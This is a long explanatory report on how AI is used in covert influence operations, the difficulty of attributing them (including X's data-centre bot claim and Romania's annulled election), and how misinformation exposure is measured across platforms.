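Other parts of the operation left a clearer public trace. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). Denials and fact-checks show that a story had become too prominent to ignore, but they also spread it further and don't show how many people believed it.

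OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It found that operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. It also wrote that the two operations it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### One website before and after AI

Measuring what operators gain from AI requires comparing their work with what they would have done without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the difference "uplift" and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Threat reports can rarely measure uplift, because a company sees operators only after they have started using its model.

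The best direct comparison of an influence operation before and after it adopted AI concerns DCWeekly, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet and belonged to the Russian network now known as Storm-1516. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Generative propaganda*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. At first the site mostly copied articles from other outlets with light changes. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles, and they left some of their instructions to the model in the published text. The researchers used these instructions to date the switch, then compared articles from before and after it.

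After it began using AI, DCWeekly published more articles and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, American adults read articles from both periods and found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones and no less credible.

That is a good result for the operators, because professional writers at other outlets had written much of the earlier text. With the model, the site kept to that standard while publishing more. Rewriting also made the copying harder to spot and let the operators add a political slant to each article.

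The study has no comparison site that didn't use AI, so it can't rule out that DCWeekly's owners hired more people or spent more money at the same time. It also covers only one site. The survey measured how people responded to an article that researchers showed them, but not how many would have come across it on their own.

### Did the audience grow?

Covert operations had trouble finding an audience before chatbots. Renée DiResta, a researcher on online propaganda, described networks from 2022 whose accounts had posted 705,864 tweets. Of these, 592,333 (84 per cent) got no likes. Tweets without likes may still have had readers, and some of the likes on the rest may have come from the networks' own accounts.

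Nobody has published a comparable total for networks that use AI, so any comparison relies on individual cases. Several of these cases look much like the older networks. In late 2025 a Chinese operation attacked Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, with memes and videos. The most popular YouTube video that OpenAI examined had four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so some of its posts may have done better before they disappeared.

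In the Rybar case, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more to a tweet's reach than whether AI had written it.

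The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but follower count probably wasn't the only factor, since the top account had about 700 times as many followers as the bottom one and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The second half doesn't follow, because AI wrote all six tweets, and we can't tell whether AI text does better or worse without human-written tweets for comparison.

### What the record leaves out

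The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, has also counted how often foreign operations use AI, and reportedly found it in 27 per cent of the operations it recorded. The figure includes only operations that analysts noticed and AI use that they recognised. An operation that generated one logo counts as much as one that wrote all its articles with a model. The figure also doesn't measure audience size, so a higher share wouldn't necessarily mean that more people had seen the material.

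The companies' reports have a different bias, because they describe only the cases that a company caught and chose to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Selecting such cases makes the average operation look more sophisticated than it is. But companies are also more likely to catch careless operators, so the reports may miss the most skilful ones entirely, and nobody knows which of these two effects is larger.

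Many requests, such as translating a text or building a website, also look harmless on their own and may or may not be part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into this "gray zone". Companies can sometimes settle such cases by sharing what they know. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian network that used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about American and British elections. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites it covers, and after OpenAI passed on its findings, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network.

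The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. They can show they are vigilant by reporting a banned network, and a finding that the network reached few people is convenient for the firm whose product it used. When OpenAI announced its 2024 cases, it said its services had brought the operations "no significant audience increase". Outsiders can look up the public posts and articles, but they can't read the prompts or see the cases the company left out.

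The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without a company seeing the prompts. The Chinese operation against Takaichi came to light only because one person involved in it also used ChatGPT. In October 2025 this person asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and it refused. About two weeks later, they asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead.

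The memes and comments that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user's reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, which used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If more operators switch to such models, the number of cases in the companies' reports could fall while the use of AI rises.

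## Why is it hard to say who is behind an operation?

Anyone who says that "China ran a bot farm" is making at least four claims: that the accounts work together, that people in China operate them, that a particular organisation employs those people, and that the Chinese government ordered the work. Each claim needs its own evidence. Journalists often treat proof that accounts are coordinated, or that someone runs them from China, as proof that the Chinese government ordered the work.

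Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) separate the claims in much the same way in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a framework published jointly by NATO's strategic communications centre and a Ukrainian government centre. Investigators may be able to name only the country an operation came from, or they may know that members of a foreign army took part but not whether they were carrying out government policy.

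Doubts about the separate claims add up. In an invented example, investigators are 95 per cent sure that some accounts are coordinated. Assuming each earlier claim is right, they are 90 per cent sure of the country, 70 per cent sure of the organisation and 60 per cent sure that the government ordered the operation. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all four claims are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 36 per cent.

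### Three kinds of evidence

Technical evidence includes internet addresses, website registrations and payments. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, copies of their sites appeared under new names. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, attributed a site to RT only if the two shared at least two technical indicators, such as a server and a Google Analytics code. A shared code is strong evidence because unrelated owners are unlikely to send their visitor statistics to the same account.

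Other traces are much weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues examine the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. The site shared an internet address with about 1,700 others and used free security certificates. Many harmless sites do the same, so these facts barely raise the odds that a site belongs to an operation. Most of the evidence in this case comes from the foundation's known link to Prigozhin.

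Behavioural evidence concerns how an operation works, including when its accounts post and whom they impersonate. Analysts often compare campaigns using DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 such behaviours. Contextual evidence concerns what the material says, when it appears and who benefits. It is poor evidence of who gave the orders, because a government's sincere supporters also repeat its claims.

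The framework also covers whether naming a culprit is lawful and wise. A government may stay silent to protect a spy, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that political leaders sometimes name a culprit on weak evidence.

### How sure, and how responsible?

Investigators usually attach a level of confidence to an attribution, but the words don't have fixed meanings. Smith and colleagues reproduce one scale on which "high confidence" means 60 to 79 per cent and anything above that is "very high". In their own worked example, "high" means at least 80 per cent. They recommend that publishers state the range they mean.

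A ten-step scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks has been adapted to describe a state's role in an operation. At the low end, the government forbids the operation or ignores it. In a "state-encouraged" operation, officials endorse or repeat its stories, and in a "state-shaped" one, there is some informal coordination with officials. In a "state-coordinated" operation, the government secretly gives practical help to people outside it. Above that, the government commands the operation through hired proxies or its own staff. Outside observers can see officials repeating a story, but they rarely see the contracts, payments and instructions that would support a claim higher up the scale.

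One example is a set of posts in late 2023 that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption. Analysts found more than 130,000 posts on the subject and flagged 86 clusters of them as probably coordinated. Linked Telegram channels posted the same material within minutes of one another, some accounts posed as Ukrainian, and a group called the Digital Army of Russia assigned posting tasks. Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia, although they had no payment records or contracts.

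The posting tasks are good evidence of organisation. The case for state involvement depends more on the campaign's messages matching Russia's and on state media repeating them. Both would also be likely if patriotic volunteers had run the campaign and state media had liked it. "High confidence" therefore seems too strong for the upper end of the range, especially as one of the two publishers belongs to a government at war with Russia.

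### Who can see what

No single investigator has all the evidence.

| Who | What they can see | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Logins, internet addresses, devices, links between accounts | See only their own service |
| AI companies | Prompts and uploaded documents | See nothing done with other companies' models |
| Outside researchers | Public posts on many platforms, website records | Have no private data |
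| Governments | Intercepted messages, informants, records obtained by warrant | Often keep the evidence secret |

A platform's data is best at showing that accounts are connected. It is less reliable for showing where they are based. X now displays each account's location, but a user who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) server in another country appears to be in that country, according to NTD's *China Floods Elon Musk's X With Porn During Unrest to Bury Dissent*.

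Investigators may correctly locate an operation and still know little about its motive. "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers, repeatedly warns that data centres will harm Indiana, and a sister page does the same for Kansas. Both are based in Bangladesh, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). The owners could be working for a client, or could have noticed that angry posts about data centres attract readers and advertising money.

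Commercial spam can also look like censorship. In 2022, spam flooded Chinese-language searches on Twitter during protests in China, and many publications suspected Beijing. The Atlantic Council's research lab, DFRLab, believes instead that the bots were advertising their services and buried news of the protests by coincidence (*Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community*, 2024). In 2026, an X executive blamed Beijing for mass spam. The Strategist complained that he gave a number of accounts but no data that outsiders could check.

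### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts while investigating "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". Two hundred of these accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid. Some included AI-generated cartoons of data centre operators enriching themselves.

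X published several screenshots but did not list the accounts, say who ran them or explain why it suspected a Chinese origin. It also did not say how many people had seen the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. In its statement, X did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the posts.

*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, has AI businesses that depend on data centres, and that X did not respond to Axios' questions. Musk's businesses give X a motive to publicise such a finding, but that doesn't make the finding false.

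Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described what looks like the same campaign. The users had asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power plants bid for payments to be available when demand is high. Accounts on X posted the comics with links to real local news and the hashtag #capacityauction, which also appears in X's screenshots. The accounts misled readers about who was behind them, but what they posted wasn't necessarily false. The latest auction had reached its price cap and secured less power than the operator wanted.

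OpenAI could say much more than X could about the people involved. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and had ChatGPT draft and edit reports on their work. From this, OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It did not name the company or the provinces, or show that any client had asked for posts about data centres. One of the work reports recommended posting about daily life and current affairs to make Facebook accounts credible, so the posts about data centres could have been partly meant to do that.

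OpenAI was more cautious about a second group, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform, and the group's requests used language typical of China's police, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users belonged to. One X account had shared an image also used by an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the two. OpenAI was not a neutral observer, because it needs data centres and accounts connected to the second group had spread false claims about ChatGPT.

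Other investigators also found foreign activity on the subject of data centres. Radio Big Boy (2026) reports that the research firm Graphika linked 119 accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, an operation affiliated with the Chinese state. Alethea, which sells online threat monitoring, counted roughly 700 mentions of anti-data-centre narratives in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day. It concluded that foreign states had exploited the grievance but not created it.

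### How people used the claim

Politicians and developers had been blaming China for months before X's announcement. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said places considering data centres were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. One widely shared report claimed Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups were working together against data centres. It offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups denied having Chinese funding, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

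Deseret News (2026) reported that some commentators treated X's statement as confirmation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna cited the statement and wrote that division in the United States was "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China" (Benzinga, *Anna Paulina Luna Says China Is 'Manufacturing' US Political Divisions*, 2026). X had attributed 200 accounts to suspected Chinese operators, which is far from enough to show that foreign countries manufactured most of the division.

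Darren Linvill of Clemson University then looked for the posts by searching his centre's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said no real people had seen the posts.

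That last remark is slightly overstated, since posts without likes may still have had readers. He also searched for only one hashtag and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so the rest may have drawn more attention. But the posts he found are a poor explanation for opposition to data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points from a survey in February and March, Axios reported. The rise came after those posts had stopped. X's own announcement about the campaign had 3.2 million views by 1 September, and seems to have reached far more people than the campaign did.

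Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, objected that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". DiResta (2026), *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, also compares the 2026 announcement, for which outsiders had a few screenshots, with earlier practice. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers data on six networks it had connected to China or Iran. Within a week, the observatory and the Atlantic Council's lab had published an analysis of what the accounts did, how far they reached and how strong Twitter's attribution was.

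### Romania's annulled election

A wrong or incomplete attribution matters far more when a court has to act on it within days. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist sympathetic to Russia, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had reported no campaign spending and had received much of his publicity through TikTok.

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released summaries from the security services. The domestic intelligence service, SRI, described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote. It also said one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. The interior ministry compared a campaign by paid influencers to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. The summaries described Russian hostility to Romania at length, but contained no proof that Russia had paid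 for or directed the TikTok campaign. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, citing manipulation of voters and breaches of the rules on campaign funding.

Later that month the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced the money behind the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition with its own candidate in the race. The party had hired an agency, which recruited influencers to describe the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Comments under their videos then promoted Georgescu. The party and the agency denied having paid to promote him. Someone may have hijacked the campaign, or viewers may have decided for themselves that the description fitted him.

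Snoop's finding undermines one of the main parallels with Russian methods, but it covers only one campaign and doesn't explain the 25,000 accounts or the $381,000. Romanian prosecutors maintained in September 2025 that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign around the election, and they charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies. But TikTok had told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign, according to documents that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in 2026. TikTok had separately reported removing a large network of fake accounts that promoted him, which it linked to a seller of fake engagement, a type of business that can serve any customer.

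There is good evidence that some accounts were inauthentic and that Romanian money paid for one influencer campaign. People still disagree about whether Russia organised or financed a decisive part of the effort, and about whether the evidence available in December 2024 justified cancelling the vote.

### What AI changes

Investigators used to look for clues in bad English. Literal translations, odd idioms and the same misspelling in many posts could point to an author's native language or a shared script. Language models remove most of these clues, so the text of a post is now weaker evidence of where it came from. Operators still make mistakes, such as the translated Russian word on the International Burke Institute's website. Russian and Chinese accounts are also behaving more like people and using AI for images and translation, according to *More Sophistication, Less Slop* by Two Six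 Technologies, a company that sells tools for tracking such operations.

Hired firms can now work more easily for clients in any country, because they need fewer staff who know the local language and politics. If such a firm posts about an Indian election one month and an American one the next, investigators can identify the firm from its habits, but not the client. They need a contract, a payment or a witness to show who ordered the work.

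Language models also make false flags easier, meaning operations designed to make someone else look responsible. A model can write English with mistakes typical of Russian speakers or imitate the slogans of a known Chinese network. Any single clue in a text is therefore less reliable, though faking years of server records and payments is still much harder. So far there is little documented evidence of models being used this way.

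AI may also make it harder to say whether accounts are inauthentic. *Cyborg Propaganda* (2026) argues that the distinction between grassroots activism and automated influence operations is collapsing. If real supporters post messages that a campaign's software has written for them, the accounts are genuine and the opinions may be too, but the posts are coordinated.

Prompt logs are a kind of evidence that hardly existed before. In the data centre case, OpenAI used them to infer the probable type of employer behind a set of suspicious accounts. But they have limits. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the users connected through VPNs, and a careful operator could also write prompts in a foreign language. Operators who switch to open-weight models leave no such logs.

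### Less access for outsiders

Since 2023, outside researchers have lost much of the access they need to check claims about who is behind an operation. From October 2018 to early 2022, Twitter published 37 datasets on state-backed campaigns from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million posts, according to X. It then restricted new datasets to approved researchers, and under Musk it largely stopped sharing them. After Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023, packages for large-scale use started at about $42,000 a month, Wired reported that year.

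Some researchers have found cheaper methods. Patrick Warren, Linvill's colleague at Clemson, described one in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. His team used commercial monitoring tools to count posts containing particular words and collected the full text of only a sample. This can show that a story is spreading, but to find out which accounts are working together, researchers need to know who posted what and when.

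Meta's CrowdTangle tool helped researchers analyse data from Facebook and Instagram, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, mainly to approved academics and nonprofit researchers, and most newsrooms lost access.

The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, including operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon. Stanford wound down most of its work in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations over accusations that it had helped the government censor Americans. DiResta rejects the accusations, writing that the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the observatory's election project 15 relevant tips in 2020, that the project thought nine were worth passing to platforms, and that none included a request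 to censor anyone. She helped run the project, so she is defending her own work, but she links to the documents.

Type Investigations (2026) describes how the same accusation has shaped American policy. The government has dismantled the Global Engagement Center, and the FBI closed its task force on foreign influence early in Donald Trump's second term, according to the Brennan Center. The intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center lost staff, and its work was divided among other offices. Republicans who backed the change argued that the center's efforts had suppressed conservatives' free speech, The Record reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also cut staff who had worked on foreign influence, according to a statement from California officials in OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). *Officials see gaps in election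 communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by October 2026 sources were describing weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry ahead of the midterm elections.

The European Union, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. Researchers can also request internal data through a national regulator, which checks their independence, their purpose and how they will protect the data. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

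In principle, outside researchers could use an Article 40 request to get the records behind a takedown and test the platform's attribution. But the research must concern risks in the EU. Research on a campaign aimed at American voters over their electricity bills would be hard to fit under that rule, and the United States has no equivalent law.

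## Does more false content mean that more people see it?

As far as anyone can measure, more false content probably doesn't lead most people to see more of it. AI has made false articles, pictures and videos much cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to look at them, and most get their news from a few familiar sources. Most of the evidence comes from websites and older social networks. The evidence is weaker for short videos that an algorithm picks for the viewer, and weaker still for chatbots, which can repeat a claim from a page that hardly anyone visits.

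### The case that fears are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that three common fears about generative AI are overblown: that it would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

They argued that a larger supply raises consumption only if people want more misinformation than they can already find. Plenty is available for free, and most of it goes unnoticed. People who consume a lot of it have the same access as everyone else but look for different things, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

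On quality, Simon and his co-authors pointed out that Photoshop has allowed people to make convincing fakes for decades. Many producers of misinformation don't bother, because a crude picture that supports the right story works well enough. Better fakes also make no difference to people who never see them, and AI can improve reliable journalism too. The researchers estimated that for misinformation to gain an advantage, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content.

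That range follows from how rare misinformation is. If it makes up 5 per cent of what people read, reliable content outweighs it by 19 to 1, and if it makes up 1 per cent, by 99 to 1. But the calculation uses a very high threshold, the point at which misinformation would overtake reliable content. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent would fall far short of that and still double the amount of misinformation people see.

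They argued that AI reduces the cost of tailoring a message to each voter but not the cost of delivering it. A campaign still has to buy advertising or build a following, and many people ignore the political messages they receive.

Simon and his co-authors based their case mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and acknowledged that the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also left out the mistakes that chatbots make on their own.

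In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), which followed the many national elections of 2024, Simon and Altay still considered attention the main bottleneck, especially during a campaign, when voters already see more messages than they can take in. But they partly revised their view on quality, and now assumed that cheap, polished output would help producers of misinformation more than news organisations, which risk their reputations if they misuse AI. They expected little harm from this because people judge a video largely by who shares it, and give more weight to shaky phone footage from the BBC than to a polished film from an unknown account.

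An operator can get around that obstacle by borrowing a trusted source's credibility, as the Iranian operation with the invented reporters did. AI helped that operation by improving the quality of its text rather than increasing the quantity, although Simon and his co-authors had considered quality improvements unimportant.

The argument from limited attention is also incomplete, because people who can't look at much more content in total could still spend more of their time on misinformation. If a false AI video replaces another false video, people see the same amount of misinformation, but if it replaces a news report or a football clip, they see more. AI images that users flagged on X spread somewhat further than other flagged images, though the way users choose posts to flag may explain the difference.

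### Low averages and heavy users

The most cited evidence that exposure is low comes from *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues. They argue that public debate exaggerates exposure mainly because people quote large numbers without a denominator. For example, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had a combined 776 million views. This was 0.04 per cent of all US views of Facebook content that quarter, which implies a total of about 1.9 trillion.

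With suitable denominators, the shares in the studies they reviewed are small:

| What researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sites among Americans' visits to news sites, around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Untrustworthy sources among political links seen on Twitter, 2016 campaign | 6.7% |
| Untrustworthy sites in web traffic, four Western countries, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| Fake news sites in Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |

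Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because a small minority gets most of the exposure. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1 per cent of Twitter users received 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. On average, people in that group therefore saw about 400 times as many such links as other users. Less than 1 per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

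Budak and her co-authors attribute this pattern more to demand than to recommendation algorithms. In one large experiment, researchers switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first, and those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the ranked feed. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, overall consumption of fringe content didn't fall noticeably, because Parler's users moved to similar sites.

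They also warned against using likes and shares to measure what people see, because people share only some of what they read. Fake news sites received 7 per cent of the clicks on links that people had publicly shared on Facebook at least 100 times, but only 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data.

Most of these studies classify whole websites instead of individual articles. This can overstate exposure, since untrustworthy sites also publish accurate articles, or understate it, since reputable outlets sometimes publish false ones. Researchers also have little data on what people see inside phone apps. Most of the figures date from before ChatGPT, and none of those given here comes from TikTok. Platforms put less effort into moderation outside the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and her co-authors expect more false content in people's media diets there. In 2020, only 13 per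 cent of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States.

### The dispute over definitions

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, replied that the prevalence of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". They also argued that misinformation influences important beliefs and behaviour, which is a separate question from how many people see it.

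One newspaper article shows how much depends on the definition of misinformation. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. The report was accurate, but nobody had shown that the vaccine caused the death. It became the most shared story on Facebook that quarter, and many people on social media would have seen only the headline. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, used it as a prime example of misleading content. Brendan Nyhan, one of Budak's co-authors, disagreed. "I don't think it's useful to call [the Tribune story] misinformation," he said in an article published by the Pulitzer Center.

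Studies that classify content by website would count this story as reliable, however many people it misled. If researchers counted such headlines as misinformation, the measured share would rise, perhaps considerably. But they would have to judge what a headline implies as well as what it states, and people disagree more often about what it implies.

Both sides also lack a figure for total exposure. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who co-wrote the reply, said in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that nobody has combined data from all the platforms people use, let alone added television and conversations with friends. Such a total would include a lot of reliable information too, so the share of misinformation could be higher or lower than current estimates.

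### Measuring what people see in Europe

The nonprofit Science Feedback and its partners have measured exposure more directly on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. They judge individual posts and give more weight to those with more views. They first measured in March and April 2025, and again that October.

For the first, professional fact-checkers drew up about 100 keywords in each language on five subjects: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The researchers used these to collect posts, then drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform in each country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so one with a million views was a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one with a thousand. This makes the result an estimate of the share of views rather than the share of posts. Fact-checkers then labelled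 each post, and the researchers calculated

prevalence = misleading posts / (misleading + credible + unverifiable posts).

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the prevalence of misinformation was highest on TikTok, at 25 per cent, and lowest on LinkedIn, at 1 per cent. About 43 per cent of the misleading posts were about health.

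The TikTok figure leaves out posts that aren't about public affairs, such as sport and cooking, so it does not mean that a quarter of what people watch there is false. In the first measurement, TikTok's prevalence fell from 20 to 11 per cent when the researchers divided by all the posts they had labelled. Those posts were found with keywords, about half of which were ambiguous or related to misinformation, so the collection probably contains more misleading posts than a random selection on the same subjects would. As an invented example, if 5 per cent of TikTok views went to posts on these five subjects, and a quarter of those views were of misleading posts, then misleading posts on these subjects would make up about 1.3 per cent of all views on TikTok.

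Much of the apparent conflict with Budak and her co-authors arises because the figures use different denominators. Misinformation can be a tiny share of everything a person sees, because little of it concerns public affairs, and still be a large share of the few posts they see on health or the war in Ukraine.

### Three sources of error

Some of the same researchers have calculated how precise the first set of figures is, separating errors due to sampling, labelling and keywords (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*).

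Sampling error arises because another random draw from the same collection would contain different posts. The estimate for TikTok is 20.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 17.9 to 22.6 per cent.

A junior fact-checker labelled all the posts in each language. To estimate labelling error, a senior colleague independently labelled a fifth of them, and the two discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. The researchers counted how often the junior's labels had changed, then simulated similar changes in the posts that only the junior had seen. This shifted the estimates more than it reduced their precision. The estimated prevalence of misleading posts on YouTube rose from 6.8 to 8.3 per cent, because the junior fact-checkers had missed more misleading posts than they had wrongly flagged.

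The choice of keywords mattered most. The researchers repeatedly drew new keyword lists at random from the original, so that some words appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated the prevalence from the posts found with each list. TikTok's interval widened to 12.6 to 25.5 per cent, and the interval for TikTok in French was 23 to 53 per cent.

The table shows the first measurement with all three sources of error included, next to the second measurement as Science Feedback published it. The last column shows the share of misleading posts in the second measurement that contained AI-generated images or video.

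| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 | AI share of misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) | 25% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
| Facebook | 14.0% (12.0–16.0) | 15% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) | 12% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) | 11% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 7.6% (6.2–9.0) | 8% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1.7% (0.9–2.6) | 1% (0.5–1.5) | 0% |

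The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly certain, but the increases are not. Science Feedback reported that prevalence on TikTok rose from about 20 to 25 per cent, but 25 per cent is within the full uncertainty interval for the first measurement. The increase on YouTube is also uncertain, though its two intervals barely overlap. The October intervals are about as narrow as intervals that account only for sampling error, so the real uncertainty in that measurement is probably larger too.

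Even the wider intervals don't cover all the error from the choice of keywords, because redrawing the list tests the effect of losing some of the chosen words but not of adding words the fact-checkers hadn't thought of. The researchers could match posts to keywords only for TikTok, YouTube and X, so the narrower intervals for Facebook and Instagram don't include error from keyword choice. Comparisons between countries are less reliable still, because a different junior fact-checker labelled the posts in each language. In the first measurement, TikTok's prevalence was 43 per cent in French and 8 per cent in Polish, and some of that gap may reflect how strict each fact-checker was.

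Science Feedback's two measurements gave similar results, which suggests that the first results were not due to chance. Science Feedback also takes this as confirmation that the results reflect lasting features of the platforms. But if the keywords favour misleading posts, both measurements would have the same bias because they used the same method.

### Interactions and AI videos

Science Feedback also compared accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation with credible ones by interactions per post per 1,000 followers. In October 2025, the low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as many on YouTube, 10 times as many on X, 9 on Facebook, 4 on Instagram and 2 on TikTok. There was no significant difference on LinkedIn.

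You can't infer much about total audiences from these ratios, because they are adjusted for followers. If an account with 10,000 followers gets 100 interactions on a post and a newspaper with a million followers gets 1,000, the small account scores ten times higher on this measure, even though the newspaper gets ten times as many interactions. Interactions are also a poor guide to views, as Budak and her co-authors warned. Follower growth is a better guide to future audiences. On most platforms it didn't differ significantly between the two groups, but on X the low-credibility accounts were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast.

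The figures for AI content are more direct evidence of whether extra supply reaches people. The shares in the table imply that about 6 per cent of the TikTok posts that counted towards prevalence were both misleading and partly AI-generated, as were about 2 per cent of those on YouTube. The AI posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total, more than two thirds of which were on TikTok. On both TikTok and YouTube, more than half of the AI posts were about health, and some impersonated real doctors or showed invented ones. Only 16.5 per cent of all the AI posts carried a visible label. The AI shares on X and Instagram are so low that they may be based on a handful of posts.

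AI misinformation therefore does reach people, at least on video platforms. Whether AI caused the rise on TikTok is still unknown. The apparent increase of about five points is close to the six points that AI posts account for, but the increase may not be real, and Science Feedback didn't measure AI content in its first round. Some of the AI videos may also have replaced other misleading videos on the same subjects. To find out whether AI added to total exposure, researchers would need to track both total exposure and the AI share over several rounds.

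### Search engines

Web articles are the clearest case in which a huge increase in supply has had a much smaller effect on what people find. Graphite, the marketing firm that classed about half of new English articles as AI-generated, also examined Google's search results in 2025 and classed only about 14 per cent of the articles there as AI-generated.

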